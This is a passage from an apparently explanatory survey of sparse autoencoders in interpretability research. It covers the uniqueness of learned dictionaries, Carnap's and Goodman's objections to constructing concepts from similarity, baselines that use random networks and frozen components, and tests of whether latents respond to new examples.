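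Nelson and colleagues generalise this example in a theorem. They construct a dictionary for which no encoder is the only good one. For any continuous encoder that uses at most k atoms per input, there is another with the same reconstruction error that uses different atoms on some inputs. The proof replaces two perpendicular atoms with two others from the same plane, as in the example. (This can require negative weights. With positive weights, the purple atoms can represent only the points between them.)

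The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. Nelson and colleagues construct one whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional space, which is unlikely for an SAE trained on real activation vectors.

Restricted isometry would rule out such alternatives. Nelson and colleagues call their weaker, checkable version the *approximate restricted isometry property*. It requires that, for two random inputs, any weighted sum of the atoms used in either code (at most 2k in total) have nearly the same length as the vector of its weights.

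Their second theorem concerns two SAEs that both have this property and reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε. It also assumes that the codes are varied:

- For each atom, some pairs of inputs have that atom in common and no other.
- Any two atoms sometimes occur in separate inputs that have no atoms in common.
- For each combination of atoms, the weights vary freely enough to fill a region.

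The two SAEs then have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does. When Nelson and colleagues later translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that their original version of the last assumption was too weak and replaced it.

Nested concepts such as "tennis" and "sport" violate the first assumption, just as they violate Garfinkle and Hillar's condition.

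It is also hard to tell whether a trained SAE meets the main condition. Nelson and colleagues measure it by adding up each pooled atom's squared cosines with the others and averaging over the atoms. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, this average would be about 0.10. But an average can hide serious failures. Two identical atoms among the 80 would add only 0.025, even though nothing would determine how to divide the weight between them. A low score therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the codes are unique.

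### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, each intended to remove an obstacle to agreement:

1. *AbsTopK* keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. A single atom can then represent a direction and its opposite.
2. A penalty on the squared cosines discourages overlap between atoms that respond to the same input. The SAE with both of these changes is called iSAE.
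3. A multistep encoder revises the code five times, using the previous code as well as the activation vector. Adding it gives iSAE-ME.

They tested the changes one after another, first on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and then on Pythia-160M. Every SAE had 4,096 atoms and k = 40. The table shows the average agreement between runs and, for Pythia, the squared reconstruction error for vectors of length one.

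| SAE | Artificial: atom similarity | Artificial: code overlap | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the full set of changes worked almost perfectly. AbsTopK had much lower code overlap than iSAE-ME, mostly because its simple encoder could not find the right codes, even though its atoms were good enough. When the researchers used orthogonal matching pursuit to compute codes from the AbsTopK dictionaries, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914.

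The comparison with TopK is less informative because the true weights could be negative. An SAE restricted to positive weights would have needed 8,192 atoms, two for each direction, but it had only 4,096.

On Pythia, AbsTopK alone gave the best agreement. A code overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents match, and 0.631 means about 31. Some of this improvement may come from the measurement. Nelson and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' matching method for their own, and that method ignores the sign of the cosine. If two TopK SAEs both contain an atom and its near opposite, the method can pair each atom in one SAE with the near opposite of its true match in the other. The atoms then seem to agree, although the paired latents are active on different inputs.

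On Pythia, the penalty reduced the overlap of the SAE's own codes but raised the overlap of codes computed by orthogonal matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472. On DINOv2, an image network, it improved both. The multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction, but it lowered agreement on both networks to below that of the ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues blame the training process and say the SAEs may also have been too small.

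These results do not contradict the second theorem, because the errors are still large. For a vector of length one, a squared error of 0.148 corresponds to a distance of almost 0.4. The results show that, at this level of error, better reconstruction need not make the dictionaries from different runs more similar. The changes also had little effect on how well single concepts could be read from a few latents, with accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four SAEs.

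### Constraints that make runs agree

If every run started from the same random weights, the runs would agree perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the network from that agreement. Other ways of increasing agreement raise the same concern to a lesser degree, because they can rule out the true dictionary along with the alternatives.

AbsTopK assumes that a direction and its opposite belong to one feature. If they represent unrelated concepts, one latent has to represent both. AbsTopK's error on Pythia is slightly higher even though each atom can now represent two opposite directions, so this result is not evidence that the assumption suits that network.

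There is more direct evidence that the penalty in iSAE causes a distortion. Nelson and colleagues generated data from clustered directions, which overlap more than random ones. iSAE-ME reconstructed this data well with a squared-cosine score of 0.230, so the true atoms probably overlap by about that much. The penalty in iSAE, without the better encoder, lowered the score to 0.095. Agreement between runs rose from 0.804 to 0.843, but the error also rose, from 0.303 to 0.319. The runs probably became more alike because the penalty pushed the overlap below its true level.

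*Archetypal SAEs*, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, restrict the atoms to the convex hull of the data, so every atom is a weighted average of activation vectors with positive weights. Nelson and colleagues report that the restriction makes the atoms more stable, while Song and colleagues warn that it may limit what the dictionary can represent.

Whether the restriction helps to find the true atoms depends on the data. Suppose every point in the colour example lies between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), and some points lie along each of these directions. With two positive weights per point, any two atoms that enclose the data fit it exactly, including red and blue. Under the archetypal restriction, only the two purple atoms, along (2, 1) and (1, 2), fit exactly. All runs would then agree on these purples, which are compounds of red and blue. If pure red and pure blue also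 occurred in the data, the restriction would select them instead.

Wang and colleagues' *ordered SAEs* extend the Matryoshka idea to every latent. They are trained so that the first latent alone reconstructs the data as well as it can, then the first two together, and so on. According to a theorem in their paper, if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and all weights are positive, the best solution is the true dictionary, ordered by how often each atom occurs. But the proof relies on earlier results for the uniqueness of the atoms. Ordering only rules out permutations, which already make no difference when dictionaries are compared using the Hungarian algorithm.

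The proof also relies on the claim that the best solution to the ordered objective has the lowest ordinary error, which is not true in general. Suppose there are two true atoms with a cosine of 0.9, half the vectors equal one atom and half equal the other, and the SAE may use only one latent per vector. The true dictionary has an error of 0.5 when only the first latent is available and 0 when both are, or 0.25 on average. If the SAE instead uses the first latent for every vector, the error is 0.095 in both cases. The wrong solution therefore scores better on the ordered objective, for the same reason that Matryoshka SAEs can suffer from hedging.

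Ordering can still help training in practice. On Wang and colleagues' artificial data, ordered SAEs came much closer to the true atoms, though agreement between runs rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2-2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed less between runs, on average, than Matryoshka SAEs. They were more stable only in the early part of the dictionary, up to a point between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents.

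Gerasimov and colleagues tried selecting stable atoms instead of constraining their geometry. They pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near duplicates, and started a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, so stability need not reduce accuracy much. However, this training made some atoms less likely to have a match in other runs.

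This method removes atoms that depend on one run's starting weights, but it cannot remove errors that the training objective favours. For example, a latent for "starts with S, except *short*" could recur in every run because absorption makes the code sparser. Peng and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which looks for atoms that also recur across dictionary sizes and datasets.

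## Sparse dictionaries as constructions from similarity (from 2024)

An error that recurs in every training run cannot be due to the random starting weights. Carnap's quasi-analysis returned wrong classes even without a random starting point, because a list of similar pairs contains too little information about the properties behind it. An SAE receives activation vectors rather than a list of similar pairs, but the vectors affect the best codes only through their similarities to one another, so some of Goodman's objections to Carnap may apply to SAEs too.

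### Why only inner products matter

Suppose we rotate the whole activation space, so that each vector h becomes Qh. If we rotate the atoms as well, every code z has the same error as before:

‖Qh − QDz‖ = ‖Q(h − Dz)‖ = ‖h − Dz‖

The L1 penalty and the number of active atoms don't change either, because z is the same. The encoder can undo the rotation if we replace W with WQ⁻¹ and b with Qb. So the best codes for the original vectors are still best for the rotated ones.

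The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If two sets of vectors have the same inner products, they differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The best codes therefore depend only on the table of inner products, which is a graded version of Carnap's list of similar pairs.

This argument and the worked examples below are derived from the training objective, not taken from the literature on SAEs or on Carnap. The argument concerns the best codes, but common training algorithms adjust each coordinate separately, so the result of an actual run may still depend on the axes.

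The nearest published step is in the work of Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If two activation vectors h and h′ have codes z and z′, and a_i is the direction of feature i, then

h·h′ = Σ z_i z′_j (a_i·a_j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of features i and j. If the directions have length one and are at right angles, only shared features contribute. If every strength is also 1, the inner product simply counts the shared features. With superposition, the directions overlap, so features that only one of the two inputs has contribute too.

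### Three items with graded similarity

Leitgeb objects that Carnap's similarity relation has no degrees. Inner products have degrees, but they do not always remove the imperfect community. Goodman's three items have the properties {r, g}, {g, b} and {r, b}. If the properties are orthogonal unit vectors and each item is the sum of its properties, each item has an inner product of 2 with itself and 1 with each of the other two.

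Now suppose instead that all three items share a property s and each also has a private one, giving {s, p₁}, {s, p₂} and {s, p₃}. The inner products are again 2 and 1, so the two sets of vectors are the same up to rotation. We therefore cannot tell from the vectors whether the three items have a common property.

Parsimony is not enough to choose between the dictionaries. In the colour coordinates, the items are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The four atoms of the second account fit into the same three dimensions if they no longer have to be orthogonal. Then s becomes (½, ½, ½), p₁ becomes (½, ½, −½), and so on. A third option is to give each item its own atom. The table compares the three dictionaries after scaling every atom to length one.

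| Dictionary | Number of atoms | Active atoms per item | Sum of weights per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| One common property and three private ones | 4 | 2 | 1.73 |
| One atom for each item | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |

The colours do better than the common property on dictionary size but worse on the L1 penalty. A bare list of the items does at least as well as both on every measure.

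A fourth item with different weights can distinguish the first two accounts. If the item is one part red and two parts green, its inner products with the first three items are 3, 2 and 1, and it still needs only two of the colour atoms but three of the four rival atoms. If it is one part s and two parts p₁, the inner products are 3, 1 and 1, and the four items span four dimensions, so no dictionary of three atoms can reconstruct them all.

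Nine items, three mixed from each pair of colours with random weights, are enough to identify the colours if we look for three atoms and allow at most two per item. As in the earlier example with three atoms, the items from each pair lie in a plane, and the planes intersect along the colours. Any other plane through the origin contains at most two of the nine items, so a different dictionary of three atoms, which also has only three planes, cannot cover all nine.

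Carnap's method fails completely on the same nine items. Any two of them share a colour, so all nine are similar to each other, and the method returns one class containing everything.

The sparse dictionary succeeds partly because the weights are real numbers and there are several samples of each combination. It also needs the limit of two atoms per item, because if each item could use three, any three independent directions would fit. Carnap assumed no fixed limit on how many quasi-components an item may have. His fourth requirement only removes superfluous ones from the list as a whole.

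### Goodman's difficulties in a sparse dictionary

In the earlier example of companionship, with the items {r, b}, {r} and {r, b}, Carnap's method found the extension of r but missed that of b.

Inner products do distinguish the second item from the others, because its inner product with itself is 1, while each of theirs is 2. The shortest code uses one atom for r alone and another for r and b combined, so the two latents have extensions {2} and {1, 3}. This time the second latent matches the extension of b, but the first is missing two of the three items that have r.

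Feature absorption has the same pattern. Both methods have trouble with nested properties, but Carnap's loses the specific property because a similarity circle includes every item that is similar to all its other members. A sparse dictionary loses part of the general property because sparse coding leaves out latents that aren't needed.

The comparison also holds for properties that always occur together, such as having a heart and having kidneys. If their strengths keep a fixed ratio, the data contain no evidence that there are two properties. If the strengths vary independently, the vectors fill part of a plane, so an SAE needs two atoms to reconstruct them, but the plane alone doesn't determine which two.

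The things that activate an SAE latent can also form an imperfect community. Suppose a latent adds up the strengths of red, round and wooden and is active when the total exceeds 1.5. If each strength is either 0 or 1, the latent is active on exactly the things that have at least two of the three properties. This is Quine's example of a set that should not count as a kind.

Training can produce such a latent when the dictionary is too small. For Goodman's three items, the best single atom points along (1, 1, 1). It is active on all three items and accounts for two-thirds of their squared length, although no property is common to all three. This resembles feature hedging, in which a narrow SAE mixes correlated features. Once red, green and blue have their own atoms, the mixed atom does not help reconstruct these items, because it adds a third colour that positive weights on the colour atoms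 cannot remove. Carnap's method does not involve reconstruction, so it does not test its classes in this way.

A latent for "blue square" is closer to an accidental intersection, like that of the red and the whistle. It is not an imperfect community, because everything in its extension is both blue and square. Carnap's remedy is to ignore small overlaps, but that would not exclude a combination that occurs often, and a separate latent improves sparsity most for frequent combinations.

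### Similar in which respect?

Goodman objected that a statement of similarity is incomplete until we say in what respect the things are similar. For an SAE, the choice of inner product plays this role. If we stretched the activation space in one direction before training, different vectors would count as similar.

When reconstruction is exact, stretching the space doesn't change which atoms reconstruct an input. For any invertible matrix R, if h = Dz, then Rh = (RD)z, so the transformed atoms reconstruct the transformed vector with the same code. For example, if we stretch the blue axis tenfold, purple moves from (1, 1) to (1, 10). Its cosine with blue rises from 0.71 to 0.995, but it is still the sum of one red and one blue atom. Rescaling the atoms to length one changes the weights, and therefore the L1 penalty, but not the number of active atoms. An exact sparse dictionary therefore depends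 only on which vectors are weighted sums of which others, which is less information than similarity provides.

Two networks can have the same features even when no linear map turns one's activations into the other's. Researchers often compare networks by representational similarity analysis, which correlates their tables of pairwise similarities. Liu and colleagues proved that, with many inputs and uncorrelated features, the score for two networks with the same features depends only on the inner products between feature directions. If both networks store the same n features along independent random directions in m dimensions, the expected score is about m/(m + n). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this is about 0.09 out of 1. In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them but packed them into fewer dimensions.

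Sparse codes removed much of this discrepancy. Liu and colleagues trained a separate TopK SAE, with the correct dictionary size, on the activations of each artificial network. When there were enough dimensions for sparse recovery, the latents of two networks matched much better than their activations did.

The researchers also compared two pretrained image networks, CLIP and DINO. In most layers, one network's latents predicted the other's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence that the networks share features, because the SAEs were trained jointly to reconstruct each network's activations from the other's codes as well as its own.

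SAEs for language models do not reconstruct exactly, so the features they learn can depend on the inner product. Suppose half the inputs are (1, 0), half are (0, 0.9), and the SAE has one latent. An atom for the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.405, and one for the second leaves 0.5, so the latent represents the first feature. If we change the inner product by doubling the scale of the second axis, the errors become 1.62 and 0.5, and the latent represents the second feature instead. Goodman's pilot and passenger differ in a similar way, since they attend to different properties of the same items.

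Training settles much of this choice. A language model learns vectors that help it predict text, so nobody has to list the relevant properties beforehand. This is like Quine's account of innate similarity, with training in place of natural selection. The vectors can also vary with context, because the model computes them for a word in a particular text. "Sweden" can have one vector in a list with Norway and another in a list with Poland.

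This meets Goodman's demand to specify the respect in which things are similar, but it doesn't answer his further claim that similarity is then redundant. If a network puts red things close together because it already represents redness, an SAE that finds a "red" atom has recovered an existing concept rather than built one from something more basic. That is acceptable to anyone who only wants to know what the network represents, but not to Carnap, who wanted to define qualities without presupposing them.

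Part of Goodman's question, why these respects count, also becomes a question about the training text and the task. The researcher chooses the ordinary inner product, which SAE training uses to measure error. It weights all coordinates equally, but later layers of the network may be much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

### What a list of directions leaves out

Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, contrasts two ways of studying concepts. Philosophers and psychologists have usually taken a "feature-first" approach, choosing features such as colour and shape and building concepts or similarities from them. Machine learning takes a "representation-first" approach, in which a network learns a space and researchers look for features in it afterwards. This avoids choosing features in advance, but the learned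 dimensions usually have no clear meaning, and Otsuka points out that interpreting them requires some idea of what a meaningful feature is. SAEs are based on one such idea, that meaningful features are the directions that make short codes possible.

Otsuka distinguishes four approaches to concepts that help to classify SAEs, though he does not discuss SAEs himself. In the similarity approach, a concept is a cluster of nearby points, as in psychological theories that classify things by their distance from a typical example.

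In the functional approach, which goes back to the philosopher Hermann Lotze, a concept is a rule about how attributes fit together. For instance, how an animal breathes has to suit how it moves. Lotze wrote in 1874 that the right symbol for a concept is a function, S = F(a, b, c, …), rather than the sum S = a + b + c + d. A sparse dictionary offers the kind of sum that Lotze rejected. For the days of the week, it can supply atoms that span the plane of the circle, but the rule that x² + y² stays constant is not one of the atoms.

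The invariance approach defines a concept by the changes that leave it intact, as a face remains the same face when it turns. It suggests choosing axes so that properties that can change independently have their own parts of the space. Hair length and hair colour, for example, should have separate parts because either can change without the other. A representation is *disentangled* if each independent change affects only its own part. An ordinary SAE cannot apply this test because its training data do not indicate which vectors come from altered versions of the same input.

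The remaining approach, abstractionism, treats a concept as the set of properties that its instances share. Its mathematical form is *formal concept analysis*, which starts from a table of items and their attributes. A formal concept pairs a set of items with all the attributes they share, provided no other item has all of those attributes. These pairs form a lattice when ordered from specific to general.

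If we treat latents as attributes, the three items with two colours each give eight formal concepts, while the account with one common property and three private ones gives only five. Each table has a unique lattice, but the inner products fit both tables. Otsuka notes more generally that the results of formal concept analysis depend heavily on the choice of attributes.

### Latents as sets of inputs

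Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, apply formal concept analysis to SAEs. They define a concept as a set of inputs and ask when latents can pick it out, either singly or as a group whose members must all be active. In an SAE with ReLU, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Two of their theorems follow from this, for concepts that are closed and bounded sets:

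- One latent can pick out a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept (the smallest convex region that contains it) does not meet the closed convex hull of all the other inputs.
- A finite group of latents can do so if and only if the convex hull of the concept contains none of the other inputs and no limit point of them.

If cold, mild and hot lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, one latent can pick out "hot". "Mild" lies between the other two, so picking it out takes two latents, one active above 0.5 and the other below 1.5. No group of latents can pick out "not mild", because any convex region that contains both cold and hot also contains mild. Gärdenfors made convexity a condition for natural properties, and here it limits what a group of latents can represent.

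The theorems allow any encoder weights, so they establish which concepts latents could represent, not which ones training will find. The same is true of the paper's upper bound on the number of concepts. With 4,096 latents and at most two per concept, there are about 8.4 million possible assignments, so the number of latents need not equal the number of concepts. In an experiment on images, requiring five latents to be active together raised the F1 score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. (F1 combines the share of selected images that are correct with the share of correct images selected, and has a maximum of 1.)

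Another theorem is that a set of inputs lies inside the region where all the latents in a group are active if and only if each of those latents is active on the whole set. We can therefore find the smallest region around any human concept that the dictionary can describe in this way, by taking all the latents that are active on every instance of the concept and finding where they are all active. If two concepts have the same smallest region, we cannot use these descriptions to tell them apart.

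The resulting lattice can contain hierarchies that the data lack. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters, none of which represented a more general concept than another. The regions for inner clusters covered 92 to 95 per cent of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70 to 73 per cent of their inner neighbours. Some clusters therefore looked like special cases of others only because of how the flat boundaries lay.

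They then examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B using the first-letter task from the research on absorption. For each concept, such as words that start with "b", they chose the latent with the smallest extension that covered 70 per cent of the instances. This extension roughly matched the concept in only 5 per cent of cases. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent something like "b near the start".

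Nested concepts fared worse. Words that start with "st", for instance, are a subset of those that start with "s", and there were 58,104 such pairs of concepts across the SAEs. Only 0.8 per cent of the pairs had latents whose extensions were nested in the same way. In 39 per cent, the selection rule chose the same latent for both concepts. The rule probably explains some of these poor results, because it chooses each latent separately and always favours a smaller extension. For "tw", for example, it chose the latent for "w" instead of the one for "t".

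From the same analysis, Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between two of the SAE's own concepts, neither of which contains the other. About half the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not start with the letter in question, although we might expect them to if a specific concept simply took over cases from a general one. In one SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens, and 306 of these activated a latent for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding".

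On this view, the companionship difficulty only loosely fits some cases of absorption, since the fragment "st" can occur in words that don't start with "s". However, these results describe only the latents. The earlier experiment with "short" suggests that the network can use "starts with S" as a property even when no latent has the right extension.

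## Whether the features belong to the network or to the method (from 2025)

A latent may look like a concept that the network never learned. Agreement between training runs cannot rule this out, so researchers have trained SAEs on untrained networks and replaced parts of the SAE with random numbers to see which of the usual signs of success disappear.

### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

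*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. The first is the model before training. The second replaces every trained weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. The third keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output, and randomises the rest.

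They trained SAEs on all the versions and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. The language model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred scored close to chance.

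The control suggests that interpretable latents can come from the input tokens themselves. A random network still starts from the same vector whenever it reads the same token, so an SAE can learn a latent for "the", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, but in random ones it was generally lower and did not grow. The SAEs had learned different kinds of latent, and the interpretability score did not reflect the difference.

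Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They also consider the possibility that the SAE describes the random network correctly. Any particular word is rare in text, so the input is already sparse, and random layers may preserve or increase that sparsity. Toy models make both possibilities plausible, but they don't establish which one applies to Pythia. If the SAE's description is correct, a latent for "the" is accurate, but it comes from the text and owes nothing to training the network.

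Some earlier results did show a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished the two in one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for small random models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, so sparsity in the input gives an SAE less help in finding it.

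### Good reconstruction without the true directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data, where the right dictionary is known, to test whether good reconstruction is a sign that an SAE has found it. Earlier tests of this kind typically had about twice as many directions as dimensions. This one used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

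When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent) recovered almost none, but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK atom. In a second version, the most common directions occurred about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.

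Almost all the recovered directions were common ones, which helps explain why the reconstruction was so good. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of directions account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore omit most of the directions and still reconstruct a typical input with little error.

The problem was also hard. By the earlier rule of k log(m/k), 20 active directions out of 3,200 need on the order of 101 dimensions, and there were only 100. By the same rule, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and 160 active would need about 980 dimensions, far fewer than Gemma's 2,304. But TopK's success in the first version shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative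 solutions.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the atoms stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
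- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder weights stay random, and only the atoms and the activation threshold learn.

If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the network's features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three. The probing test measures how accurately the best one or five latents predict whether a text contains a certain concept, where chance is 0.5. The editing test copies latent values from one token to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages the model's success at changing the first fact and keeping the second.

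The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active on average.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

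In an interpretability test where guessing would score 0.5, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did well at probing but badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three training runs for each SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that they perform equally.

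The editing score also has a high floor. An edit that changes nothing fails the first half of the test and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so the test hardly distinguishes the two on that layer.

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest of the baselines on Gemma, but it is not fully random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random atom is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But an atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, which is above the 0.4 at which Leask and colleagues counted latents in Gemma as counterparts. A stricter version of the baseline sets the minimum cosine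 at 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction. That SAE still scored 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, which is harder to attribute to learning in the decoder.

Both decoder baselines still train the encoder, and the interpretability and probing tests depend only on when a latent is active. A latent with a random atom can therefore still be active on a coherent set of inputs. A trained network tends to put similar inputs close together, so a latent that is active in some small region will probably be active on similar inputs, wherever the region lies. An interpretable latent would then be good evidence that the network groups similar inputs, but poor evidence that the latent's direction is one of the network's units.

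Korznikov and colleagues answer the defense that groups of latents, rather than single ones, capture the features by reporting that the baselines stay close even when the probe uses five latents. But the fully trained SAE's lead over the best baseline in the table grows from 0.03 to 0.05, as one would expect if training spread some concepts over several latents. The researchers present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and recommend the baselines as a minimum standard for new designs.

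They also noticed that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance after a twentieth of its training, when most of its atoms were still close to their random starting values. By the end of training it explained 86 per cent. If atoms never move far from these values, that would help explain why runs with different seeds disagree.

### The shape that each type of SAE assumes

Even an SAE that beats every random baseline may find only some kinds of concept. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, derive this from the form of the encoder. The encoder first computes v = Wh + c from the activation vector h. It then replaces v with the nearest point in some set S of permitted codes:

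z = argmin ‖π − v‖² over all π in S

For a ReLU SAE, S contains every code without negative entries. For TopK, a code in S must also have at most k non-zero entries. Training chooses the atoms and encoder weights that best reconstruct the data, using only codes the encoder can produce. This is a nested optimisation problem, and the inner problem differs between types of SAE.

The choice of S limits each latent's *receptive field*, the set of all points in activation space where the latent is active:

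Fᵢ = {h : zᵢ(h) > 0}

A latent's receptive field is its extension over the whole space, not just over actual inputs. For a latent to be active on all instances of a concept and on nothing else, its receptive field must contain those instances and exclude all other inputs. Hindupur and colleagues call the resulting relation a duality. We can work out how concepts must be arranged for a given type of SAE to find them, or what type of SAE to build for a given arrangement.

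| Type of SAE | Receptive field | What it assumes about a concept |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates it from other concepts |
| TopK | A union of pyramids | Its direction separates it from other concepts, and all concepts have the same number of dimensions |

One experiment tested this with clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could cut off the clusters far from the origin, but not those close to it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on a far cluster but never got above 0.5 on a near one, however many latents were active. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In another experiment, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was greater than the cluster's dimension.

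Hindupur and colleagues then used the duality in the other direction to design *SpaDE*, an SAE for concepts that are separated by distance. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The encoder multiplies the squared distance from h to each prototype by −λ, then finds the code nearest to the result whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. In the earlier example, cold, mild and hot lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. With a prototype at each of these points and λ = 1, the input 1 gives scaled squared distances of (−1, 0, −1), and the nearest permitted code is (0, 1, 0). A single latent therefore picks out "mild", which took two latents in a ReLU SAE.

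SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both the near and the far cluster. Its latents were also the most specific to image classes in DINOv2. But the clusters and the image classes are mutually exclusive, whereas many concepts in a text occur together. SpaDE can also split one concept into special cases. Because the researchers chose the classes, a perfect score shows only that a latent matches a human category.

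Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no type of SAE will be best for every network. This also means that two types could each give the same dictionary in every run, yet their dictionaries could differ from each other, which is more worrying for uniqueness.

### Whether a latent responds to new examples

The texts that activate a latent most strongly don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. For example, a latent that seems to represent harmful requests may respond to only some of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's *sensitivity* as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its known examples.

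Most earlier tests began with a written description of a latent and looked for texts that fitted it. If a text didn't activate the latent, the latent could be unreliable or the description could be wrong. Tian and colleagues instead gave a language model 15 short passages that activated the latent, with no description, and asked for ten more like them. They then counted how many of the new passages activated the latent.

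They applied the test to 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were at fault, they had human judges compare 62 of the texts that failed to activate the latent with the original passages, without knowing which texts had failed. The judges rated 79 per cent as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 per cent for passages that did activate the latent.

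Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in seven types of smaller SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were meant to cope better with size. Feature absorption is one likely cause. The averages exclude rare latents and latents that need a longer passage to become active. These exclusions removed about half of the latents in the smaller SAEs and 79 per cent in the largest, and the sensitivity of the excluded latents is unknown.

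A miss may come from the network rather than from a defect in the SAE. The judges found the texts alike in ways that people notice, but the network may process them differently for a reason that no reader would see. We would have to examine what the network does with the texts to find out.

### Similar directions, different effects

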